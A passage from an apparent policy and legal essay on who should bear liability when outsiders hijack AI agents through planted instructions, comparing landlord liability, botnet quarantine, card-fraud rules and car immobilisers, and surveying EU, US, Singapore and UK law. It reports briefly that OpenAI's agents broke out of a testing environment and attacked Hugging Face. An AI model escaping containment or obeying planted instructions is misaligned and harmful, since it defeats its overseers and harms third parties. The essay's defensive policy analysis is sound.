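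Victims can more easily prove that a defendant "should have known" than prove the intent that the Supreme Court required in *Cox*. But the trafficking law would be a poor model for agents because it also requires the defendant to benefit from the wrongdoing. A hotel earns money from every room a trafficker rents, whereas a deployer usually gains nothing when someone hijacks its agent.

### Whether pressure on owners reduces crime

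The best evidence on owners comes from studies of pressure by police and city officials. These studies show whether owners can reduce crime when they have a strong enough reason. They did not test private lawsuits, so they can't show whether the threat of a claim like Kline's makes buildings safer. Researchers can hardly assign lawsuits to landlords at random, as they can with police visits.

#### San Diego's landlords

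*Improving the Management of Rental Properties with Drug Problems* (Eck and Wartell, 1998) reports a randomised trial at 121 rented properties in San Diego where the police had recently taken action against drug dealing. The police did nothing more at 42 of them. They sent the owners of another 42 a letter that offered help and warned that the city could go to court, which could close the property for up to a year and fine the owner up to $25,000. They also wrote to the owners of the remaining 37, then arranged for a detective to meet each owner at the property, usually with a building inspector, and agree a plan.

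After adjustment for earlier crime, properties in the control group had about three reported crimes each over the next 30 months, and those in the meeting group had 60% fewer. Nearly half of that reduction came in the first six months. The letter group had about 13% fewer crimes than the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The result for meetings is fairly strong but has some limits. The researchers accepted a one-in-ten risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, twice the usual level, because they expected to have few properties to study. The meetings combined a threat with practical help, so the trial can't show which mattered more. Of the 103 owners who answered a question about improvements, almost 40% said they could spend nothing. That makes the fall in crime more impressive and suggests that the changes that mattered were cheap, such as evicting a dealer.

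#### Oakland's Beat Health programme

Oakland's police ran a similar programme called Beat Health, in which officers visited owners, brought in city inspectors and threatened legal action over drug dealing. The National Institute of Justice's *Controlling Drug and Disorder Problems* (1999) describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 properties to Beat Health and 50 to ordinary police patrols. Between the year before the programme and the year after it, calls to the police about drugs fell by nearly 7% at the Beat Health properties and rose by nearly 55% at the others. There was no significant difference in violent crime, property crime or disorder.

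Most of the gap therefore came from the patrolled properties getting worse. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the programme seems to have done more to prevent an increase than to remove an existing problem. Mazerolle, Roehl and Kadleck (1998), in *Controlling Social Disorder Using Civil Remedies*, report that only about 2% of Beat Health cases led to formal court action, and the city sued none of the trial's owners during the year researchers tracked them.

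#### Chula Vista's motels

Chula Vista, a California city near the Mexican border, went further and held motels responsible for results. Some of its motels generated far more calls to the police than others that charged similar prices on the same streets. Between 2003 and 2005, officials held meetings, inspected buildings and sent each motel a report of its calls. Calls fell by only 7% between 2001 and 2005, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Reducing Crime and Disorder at Motels and Hotels in Chula Vista, California* (2009).

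In August 2006 the city council passed an ordinance that required every motel to have an annual permit from 2008. The city could refuse a permit to a motel with too many calls to the police. The police set the standard at 0.61 calls per room per year, the median for the city's motels in 2005. Each motel could choose how to meet it, since one might need to screen its guests and another to control who came through the gate. Over the whole project, calls fell by 49% and recorded crimes by 70%. Schmerler (2017), in *Crime & Disorder at Motels*, reports that calls were still 34% down a decade after the ordinance passed.

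An academic evaluation compared these motels with similar ones at least ten miles away. According to *Reducing Chronic Nuisance Through Regulatory Policy*, a summary by the state's Oregon Knowledge Bank, the worst motels improved by 68% and middling ones by 36%, mostly after the ordinance took effect. But the main measure was calls to the police, and managers told the researchers that a call could count against their permit, so some of the fall may reflect unreported crimes. The 70% drop in recorded crime also suggests a real improvement, though the police learn of many crimes from calls.

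Property owners changed little when they only received information, as with San Diego's letters and in Chula Vista's first few years. Most of the improvement came after officials followed up in person or put the business at risk.

### Displaced crime and evicted tenants

Closing one address to drug dealers may send them to another. Eck and Wartell counted crimes only at the properties in the trial, so they could not tell whether dealers had moved next door. In Oakland, drug calls in the area around residential Beat Health properties fell by 16%, which suggests that the neighbours benefited too. Mazerolle, Price and Roehl (2000), in *Civil Remedies and Drug Control*, found possible displacement around commercial properties, most noticeably around those that received only ordinary patrols. Each group had just seven commercial properties, so this is weak evidence either way. The Chula Vista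 evaluation found no sign that crime had moved to other motels within three miles, but it did not measure whether some had moved to flats or private houses.

Some tenants lost their homes, which is a more certain harm. Owners evicted tenants at 19 of the 50 Beat Health properties, and some tenants elsewhere left before they were evicted. In San Diego, owners were more likely to evict the suspected dealer when the police intervened more heavily. Some of these evictions protected the neighbours. But a landlord under threat of a fine has little reason to wait for proof, and an eviction can also put a suspect's family out of their home. Neither trial reported what happened to the tenants afterwards. Tenant groups in San Diego have objected to a related scheme that trains landlords to look for signs of crime, and Voice of San Diego quotes one organiser who calls it a "snitch society program".

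Counting calls against a motel's permit also gives its manager a reason to discourage a victim of domestic violence from phoning the police, or to ask her to leave. Of more than 930 calls from Chula Vista's motels in 2000, 91 concerned domestic violence. Costa Mesa, another Californian city, fines motels with too many calls but does not count reports of domestic violence or requests for an ambulance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa to slap hotels with fines for too many police calls* (2014). That exemption avoids the mistake Britain made when it fined lorry drivers who reported stowaways in their own lorries.

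### From buildings to agents

The reasoning in *Kline* applies well to agents. A person whose messages sit in someone else's mailbox can't restrict the agent that reads it, just as a tenant can't staff the lobby, but the deployer can narrow the agent's permissions in a few minutes. The analogy is weaker when the victim has no relationship with the deployer. Kline was a tenant of the landlord she sued, and Posecai was a customer. Georgia's bill rules out negligent-security claims by anyone who was not on the property, and many victims of agents are more like passers-by in the street than tenants or customers.

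Past incidents warn a deployer just as they warn a landlord. If someone has already hijacked an agent through a planted message, its deployer can't claim the second attack was a surprise. Failed attempts should count too, since a failed break-in also shows that burglars are interested in a property. But under Georgia's requirement of actual knowledge, deployers would again benefit from not reading their logs.

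Georgia's definition of a warning would also exclude the kind most useful with agents. Adnan Khan told Cline how an attacker could take over its issue-sorting agent, but he could not have said who would do it or when. Warnings about agents usually describe a weakness, often before anyone has exploited it, and a deployer can fix the weakness without knowing who will attack.

The balancing test is the most useful lesson here because it makes the required precaution depend on the risk. Narrowing an agent's permissions, like fixing broken lights, is a small enough burden to require on fairly general evidence of danger. Paying a person to approve every action is a heavier burden, like hiring a guard, and a court could reserve that requirement for agents that can do serious harm or that attackers have already exploited.

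Posecai's expert could count crimes on the same block, and Georgia can draw a line at 500 yards, because robbers have to travel. However, an agent can be attacked from any country, so a deployer in a quiet town is no safer than one in a city. The nearest equivalent to a neighbourhood is the group of agents that use the same model or software for the same kind of work. An attack that succeeds against one of them may work against the others within hours, so a rule that made deployers liable only after a first incident of their own would leave many victims uncompensated. But deployers, unlike shopkeepers who hear about nearby robberies, learn of attacks on similar agents only if someone publishes them.

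Florida's assessment every three years would be too infrequent for agents, whose risks change much faster than those of a block of flats. Officials would also have trouble repeating San Diego's meetings, because San Diego found the landlords in its property records and no such record exists for agents. Automated warnings would be a much cheaper way to reach deployers whose agents are visible online. But San Diego's letters had no clear effect on crime, and Cline was slow to act even on Khan's detailed warning.

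## Hijacked computers, card fraud and car theft

An infected home computer or camera resembles an exploited agent more closely than a building does. It runs while its owner is away, an attacker can reach it from any country, and it often keeps working normally while it attacks someone else. Internet providers already warn the owners of infected devices, and researchers have tested how well those warnings work. Bank fraud and car theft are also useful comparisons because banks and vehicle registries keep records of them, so researchers can check what happened after a rule changed.

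### Infected computers and internet providers

A botnet is a network of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely, for example to send spam or host fake bank websites. Owners could prevent many infections by installing updates or changing a password. But strangers suffer most of the harm, and owners often don't know their machines are infected. Courts have almost never made owners pay, partly because suing them one by one is expensive.

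In 2008 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and colleagues proposed making internet providers liable instead. They also wanted providers to owe fixed damages for responding slowly to requests to remove infected machines. A provider doesn't cause the infection, but it knows which customer is using an address and can contact that customer or cut the connection.

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) examines whether providers could make a difference, using data from a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had ever published or used. About 138 million internet addresses connected to the trap between 2005 and 2008. Botnets sent most spam at the time, so these addresses roughly show where the infected machines were. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of them, and 50 for more than half. A government could realistically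 put pressure on 50 large companies, but not on millions of computer owners.

Providers with similar numbers of customers often differed a hundredfold in how many infected machines they had, and could differ more than tenfold even within one country. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that providers have considerable freedom to decide how much they do about infections. That seems right, but the data are observational. Some providers block the route that spam normally takes, which hides infections from a spam trap, and customers differ in education and in how much pirated software they use. The study therefore can't show that a provider with a bad record would match a good one by copying its methods.

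Providers did little at the time. One with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month, though an infection rate of only 1% would have meant 40,000 customers.

### Cutting customers off

The strongest evidence on what providers can achieve comes from a randomised trial reported in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019). The trial involved customers of a medium-sized European provider who had devices infected with Mirai, malware that attacks cameras, video recorders, storage drives and routers, often by trying factory-set passwords.

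Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, limiting them to 41 approved sites, including webmail and online banking, and showing them a browser page that explained the infection and how to remove it. It also emailed them this information. The second group received only the email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days.

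| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email had no measurable effect. Quarantine reduced the share of customers still infected from 26% to 8%. Customers were assigned at random, so this result is causal, but the groups were small, and the difference amounts to about seven customers out of 40.

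Quarantine was hard to ignore, whereas only half of the 16 emailed customers whom the researchers interviewed remembered getting the message. In their messages to the provider, nearly 40% of the quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got the email. Most quarantined customers got rid of the infection, though many misunderstood the problem. Almost a third said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera.

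The penalty was also mild. A customer could restore the connection immediately by describing on a form what they had done, and lost that option only after repeated quarantines within 30 days.

Three-quarters of the customers who were not notified also got rid of the infection, probably because Mirai disappears when a device restarts. Only 5 of 97 customers quarantined in an earlier phase were reinfected in the following five months, although most vulnerable devices in the laboratory were reinfected within an hour. The researchers could not explain the difference. Hijacked agents may not recover so easily, since restarting an agent does not cancel a stolen key.

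Quarantine causes problems for customers and providers. In the earlier phase, 18 of the 97 customers said they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. About half of all quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who only got an email. The provider pays for those calls while strangers get most of the benefit, so Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers will adopt quarantine voluntarily.

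The provider also reached few of its infected customers. It acted on a daily list from a non-profit organisation, and that list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers' sensors detected. Business customers were exempt from quarantine, so the trial did not test how businesses react to losing a service they depend on.

### Rules for device makers

Britain has since tried to prevent such infections by regulating manufacturers. Regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, in force since 29 April 2024, ban makers of connected consumer devices from giving every unit the same default password. Makers must also publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. Importers and retailers have duties too, and the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever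 is higher.

The password rule targets the weakness that Mirai exploited, and it protects owners who never change a setting. The update rule is weaker because it requires makers to disclose how long they will provide updates but doesn't set a minimum. Devices sold before the rules took effect can stay in use with their old passwords.

There is no good estimate yet of how much the rules have reduced infections. A fall in total infections would not by itself show that the rules worked, since botnets grow and shrink for many other reasons. A better test would compare devices of the same type made just before and just after the rules took effect, as economists have done with cars.

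### Disputed cash withdrawals

Suppose a cash machine withdrawal appears on a customer's account, and the customer denies making it. The customer can keep the card and PIN safe, but only the bank can inspect or repair its computers. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson compared what happened in countries that resolved such disputes differently.

American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, British banks became careless and eventually suffered a wave of fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively.

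The British approach could be hard on customers. John Munden, a policeman, complained about withdrawals he said he had not made, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996 after his building society refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems. Britain now requires banks to refund most unauthorised payments.

Anderson's explanation makes economic sense, since a bank that can blame its customers has little reason to look for its own mistakes, but the evidence for it is limited. American and British banks differed in many ways besides who had to prove what, and the comparison has no measurements from before and after a rule change. Anderson's argument is more persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof, because a deployer controls the record of what its agent read and did, and a victim usually can't see it.

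### Chip cards in American shops

Criminals used to copy the magnetic stripe of a payment card and spend money with the copy. A chip makes this much harder, but only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Until October 2015, the American bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit used in a shop. The card networks then shifted the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, so the shop's side paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop still used the stripe.

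The change in liability solved a coordination problem. A shop gained little from buying a new terminal while the bank covered its losses, and a bank gained little from issuing chip cards that few shops could read. After the change, whichever side delayed risked paying for the fraud. The card networks imposed the change through their contracts, without new legislation.

The Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person card fraud fell 21%, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Over the same year, fraud in remote purchases, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose by about $400 million.

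Some of the increase in online fraud would have happened without displacement, because online shopping was growing quickly. The fall in in-person fraud also can't be attributed entirely to the shift in liability, because there was no comparable group of American shops outside the new rule. But chips offer no protection when a customer types a card number into a website, so a thief with stolen card numbers could easily use them there instead.

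### Compulsory refunds for tricked transfers

In another kind of fraud, which British banks call authorised push payment fraud, the customer makes the payment. A criminal poses as a builder, a bank or a romantic partner and persuades the customer to transfer money. The customer could refuse, but a skilled criminal is good at preventing that. The customer's bank can delay a suspicious payment or phone the customer, and the receiving bank can look for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money.

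Many large British banks had signed a voluntary code for refunding scam victims. In 2023 signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%. The receiving bank generally paid nothing in either case. Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required refunds of up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were not careful enough, except where a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The scheme doesn't cover transfers abroad or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

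#### What the evaluation found

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the scheme's first year with April to December 2023. The value of scams was about 21% lower, or £73 million a year, after allowing for the usual summer peak. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though small scams increased again in spring and summer 2025.

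These figures count scams by the date they happened. Industry statistics show an increase in 2025 because they count claims when firms close them, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report one. Because of this reporting delay, the evaluation can't yet show what happened to investment scams.

Every firm came under the rule at the same time, so there is no control group. Instead, Frontier Economics examined whether fraud fell most at the firms with the strongest new reason to prevent it. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments received reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%, and some did not reduce them at all.

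That pattern is evidence that refunds changed firms' behaviour, but it is not conclusive. A firm with an unusually bad record in 2023 was likely to improve somewhat even without the rule. Some of the worst firms also had yet to install basic controls, and regulators were already pressing them about other financial crime. Interviews strengthen the case. One firm outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to order a review, after which it began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming ones more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

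The regulator had also begun publishing how well each large bank prevented fraud and refunded victims. Firms used the rankings to compare themselves with competitors, but few described them as a main reason for investing in prevention. There was no clear sign that customers were leaving the worst performers.

#### Fraud that moved abroad

After several fairly stable years, losses from scam payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the refund rule caused all of that increase, more than half of the £73 million reduction came from scam payments moving to foreign accounts. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and the main estimate already includes many of them.

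Whether the scheme was worth its cost depends largely on how much fraud it displaced. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so a £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics also calculated a version that adds £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracts £39 million for the increase abroad, which gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the benefit is probably positive because online payments and AI tools would have increased fraud without the scheme, which is plausible but impossible to measure.

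Victims are clearly better off. Firms now refund 65% of all money lost to these scams, up from 54%, and 88% of money lost to scams within the scheme (PSR, 2026). There is little sign so far that customers have become careless because they expect a refund, as some people had feared. But only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

Some interviewees in the evaluation objected that the scheme leaves out online platforms and telephone companies, where many scams begin. Banks can stop a payment but can't remove the advertisement that led to it. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026.

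### Engine immobilisers

With an immobiliser fitted, thieves can't start a car by connecting its ignition wires. Owners could have bought one, but few did. Thieves took only about one Dutch car in 200 each year, and people tend to neglect rare risks. The EU therefore required manufacturers to fit immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. Buyers presumably paid for the device through slightly higher prices, and owners and their insurers still bore the cost of thefts.

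#### The Dutch estimate

Car theft was already changing for other reasons, so simply comparing totals would be misleading. *The Engine Immobilizer*, a working paper by van Ours and Vollaard (2013), uses the fact that manufacturers made immobilizers standard on different models in different years between 1995 and 1998. Using Dutch records for 24 models, it compares cars of the same model made before and after the change, adjusting for each car's age and the general level of theft in each year.

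Cars with an immobiliser were 72% less likely to be stolen. Cars without one became 26% more likely to be stolen once protected versions were on the market, although that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46%. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%. It calculates that fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each prevents one theft, at a total cost of €1,700.

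This is good causal evidence because the rule depended on when a car was made, not on how attractive it was to thieves. The main assumption is that no other security feature spread as suddenly at the same time. Central locking and alarms spread much more slowly, which supports this assumption.

The subtraction is less satisfactory, because the effect on total theft depends on how many cars have the device. Suppose a quarter of cars have immobilisers, all cars were equally at risk before, and theft of the older cars without them has already risen by the full 26%. Total theft rises by about 1.5%, because unprotected cars outnumber protected ones three to one. Once nine in ten cars have the device, total theft is about 62% lower than before. Displacement was probably smaller when few cars had immobilisers, so total theft may not have risen at first. The example still shows why owners of older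 cars could be worse off for years under a rule that eventually helps almost everyone.

#### A larger effect in America?

Farrell (2025) argues in *The great American car crime decline* that the Dutch estimate is too low. It excludes sports and luxury cars, which thieves particularly wanted and which often got immobilisers early. It also measures displacement in years when there were still plenty of older cars to steal. In American data, theft of models with immobilisers fell by 80% compared with a matched group of models without them. Farrell concludes that immobilisers caused the whole American decline in car theft, about 80% between 1990 and 2020.

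The first two criticisms are reasonable, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. If thieves switched from protected models to those in the comparison group, the gap between the groups would exaggerate how much theft the device prevented. Van Ours and Vollaard also estimated that only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser by 2010. The device could explain most of the decline only if manufacturers fitted it first to the cars that thieves most wanted. Farrell argues that they did, because American law encouraged them to protect high-risk models.

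The effect was almost certainly to reduce theft. A review that Farrell cites found that 15 of 16 studies reported less theft, and that joyriding fell more than thefts where the car was never recovered. Casual thieves gave up more easily than professionals, who could steal the key or tow the car away. Thieves took about ten years to learn how to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

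Australia also reduced theft of older cars, which Farrell attributes to a national programme to fit immobilisers to cars already on the road. Without such a programme, a rule for new products leaves the old ones exposed until people replace them.

### Comparing the designs

The table below leaves out the British device rules and Anderson's comparison of banks, because neither has a usable measure of how much exploitation fell.

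| Change | Who had to act | Measured effect | Where exploitation may have moved | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Owners of infected devices | 8% still infected, compared with 26% | Not measured | Yes, randomly assigned |
| Immobilisers | Car manufacturers | Theft down about 40% after displacement | Older cars | Yes, cars made before the change |
| Compulsory refunds | Sending and receiving banks | Scam losses down 21% | Foreign accounts | No |
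| Chip liability | Banks and shops | Fraud in person down 21% in a year | Online purchases | No |

The percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things over different periods. The two results with a control group are the most reliable, and neither came from making someone pay damages.

#### Moving the loss

Compulsory refunds and the chip rule put the loss on companies that could improve the system. Those companies were easy to identify, could afford to pay, and handled enough payments to see patterns that no single customer could. A large business that runs thousands of agents is in a similar position. Someone with one agent on a laptop is more like the bank's customer, because they see few attacks and can't repair the model.

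Sharing the loss can also encourage a company that previously paid nothing to take precautions. Receiving banks had little financial reason to look for criminals' accounts until they owed half of each refund. For agents, the equivalent might be to divide losses between the deployer and the developer. But an equal split worked for banks partly because a regulator could require every firm to join the scheme and follow the same claims process.

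#### Building in protection

Immobilisers protected owners who never thought about car theft. A secure default would also protect people who install an agent and leave its settings alone, and a developer can update software much faster than a country can replace its cars. Isolation and narrow permissions make good defaults because they keep working whatever a hijacker writes.

Resistance to hijacking is harder to build into an agent permanently. The immobiliser blocked a crude method of car theft for about ten years, whereas attackers can test new instructions against an agent thousands of times a day. Owners also had no reason to switch off an immobiliser, since it never got in their way, but a deployer may remove a restriction that stops an agent from doing its job.

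#### A quick consequence for the owner

Quarantine worked on people who understood little about the problem, regardless of how much money they had. A fine or a lawsuit would have reached them months later, if at all. Suspending a hijacked agent would also stop the attack at once, whether or not the deployer responded.

However, somebody has to detect the hijacking first. Machines infected with Mirai scan the internet for others to infect, so outside sensors can spot them. An agent that leaks a few private emails may show no outward sign of trouble. Neither quarantine nor an immobiliser compensates victims. Of the four changes in the table, only compulsory refunds were designed to return money to victims.

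## What current law requires of those who deploy agents

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the EU and the United States do not specifically require deployers to stop outsiders from hijacking their agents. The duties that apply come mostly from older rules on personal data, cybersecurity and negligence. Whether a victim can use them depends heavily on where the harm happens and the kind of loss.

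### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. A deployer's main duties are in Article 26, which applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of such a system must:

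- use it as its instructions direct, and assign competent people with real authority to oversee it;
- monitor it, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it may be dangerous even when used as instructed;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- report serious incidents immediately.

Most agents fall outside the high-risk class. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Cline's agent for sorting problem reports met neither condition, and neither does an assistant that books a plumber's appointments. Classification depends more on what an agent is used for than on its technology. The industry foundation AAIF gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, which may carry few duties until someone connects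 it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes has no deployer's duties.

The high-risk class may be wider than this. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider (the Act's term for its supplier) clearly excludes high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if such uses were still feasible and foreseeable. A broadly capable office agent could then be high-risk even at a firm that only uses it to sort mail.

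Even so, Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 26 does not require deployers to anticipate or mitigate new malicious uses of an agent, including hijacking. The Act places the duty to resist outside attack on the provider. They find this worrying because deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, and so may have the most control over it in practice.

This reading fits the text, but the duty to follow instructions could matter more than it suggests. If the provider's instructions forbid an agent from reading email from strangers and making payments in the same session, a deployer who ignores them breaks the law. But the duty is only as good as the instructions, and a provider has a commercial reason not to write ones that make its product less useful.

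None of this is in force yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will mostly stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that deploys an agent in 2027 and then leaves it alone could avoid Article 26 for years, even though neglected agents are among the easiest to exploit.

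Every business that deploys AI must take measures to support its staff's understanding of the systems they use (Data Protection Report, 2026). Training could help an employee recognise a hijacking, but the Omnibus weakened this rule, which previously required businesses to ensure that their staff were knowledgeable enough.

Where the Omnibus does address foreseeable misuse, it makes providers, not deployers, responsible for guarding against it. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. A provider breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards, but a deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making them. If an outsider hijacked a deployer's agent to produce such images, the deployer would not be in breach, however carelessly it had set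 up the agent.

The Act gives victims no right to compensation either. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### European rules on products, data and security

The new Product Liability Directive helps some victims, though their claims are against producers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A producer is liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the producer owes the victim. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove.

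Whether an agent's weakness to hijacking counts as a defect is an open question. Under the directive, the test is what safety people are entitled to expect, taking cybersecurity requirements into account. A producer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a language model to resist every hijacking attempt, since no one knows how to build one that does. It would have more trouble defending an agent that came without payment limits or an approval screen. The directive lets producers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but hijacking has been public knowledge for years.

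The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data such as family photographs. It excludes purely financial loss, the harm a hijacked agent is most likely to cause. It also excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity, which might rule out a claim over OpenClaw. A deployer normally counts as a producer only if it substantially modifies the software, and changing an agent's permissions probably would not be enough.

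For deployers, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more than either of these laws. Article 32 requires anyone who handles personal data in the course of business to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. This standard is close to the test Learned Hand used for the barge, and it already requires a company to consider what could go wrong if a stranger writes to an agent that can read customers' files. Regulators can fine a company for poor security, and victims can claim compensation under Article 82.

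The CJEU explained the rule in 2023, in a case about hackers who had stolen the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax authority. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate. A deployer who kept no logs and never reviewed its agent's permissions would struggle to prove this. The court also held that a victim's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage.

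The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires most medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital services to manage security risks, including through access controls. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, applies to manufacturers of connected products and software. Neither law has specific rules for agents, and neither would normally apply to a small letting agency as a deployer.

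### The United States

Federal law has no special rules for deployers of agents. Forkast cites a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report that found no federal guidance specifically about them.

California has gone further than most states. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

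This limits the law's effect in exploitation cases. Suppose a planted email makes an agent leak a customer's records. The deployer can't argue that the agent chose to obey the email, but it can still make the more persuasive argument that a criminal wrote the email and the deployer could not have foreseen the attack. The victim has to rely on California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

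Two lawsuits will test the new law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A non-profit sued the company over the attack, and the State of California later did too (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026; Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI calls the non-profit's suit "completely without merit". No outsider exploited the agents, so neither case is likely to settle what a deployer owes when one does.

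Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, run a risk management programme and assess the systems' effects each year. In May 2026 the state replaced it with an act that removes all three requirements (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect.

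Victims of hijacking lost less protection from this change than it might seem, because the old duty of care covered only algorithmic discrimination. The risk management programmes might have led some companies to notice an agent with too much access, though they were not designed for that. The replacement, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Deployers will have to tell people about these systems, explain unfavourable decisions and keep records for three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summary confirms that it gives individuals no new right to sue.

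#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies that they could not avoid responsibility by calling an agent "rogue". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) takes this to mean that responsibility will rest with the people who gave the agent its instructions and authority.

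Ferguson has been more cautious about penalising companies for misuse by outsiders. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls Ferguson's argument that punishing a developer because third parties could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, after Ferguson became chairman. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) likewise describes a federal policy of pursuing deceptive claims while limiting legal theories that might hold back innovation.

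The two positions are compatible, because Rytr supplied a tool, whereas a deployer runs its agent and decides what it can access. The FTC also has a long record of acting against companies whose weak security let strangers in. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat inadequate security as an unfair practice. The same reasoning could apply to a company that left an agent's control page open. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, and victims can't sue under the FTC Act.

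### Singapore, Britain and China

Singapore has the most specific guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. These are largely the precautions that work best against hijacking. The framework is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done.

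Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements. The regulator has enforced this requirement after attacks by outsiders. In 2019 it fined the health group SingHealth and its technology provider a total of S$1 million after hackers stole 1.5 million patients' details.

Britain has no general AI statute, but its Information Commissioner considers that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. In October 2025 the Commissioner fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed 6.6 million people's data. Capita's systems had raised an alarm within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. The Commissioner would probably show little leniency to a deployer who ignored a similar alarm about an agent.

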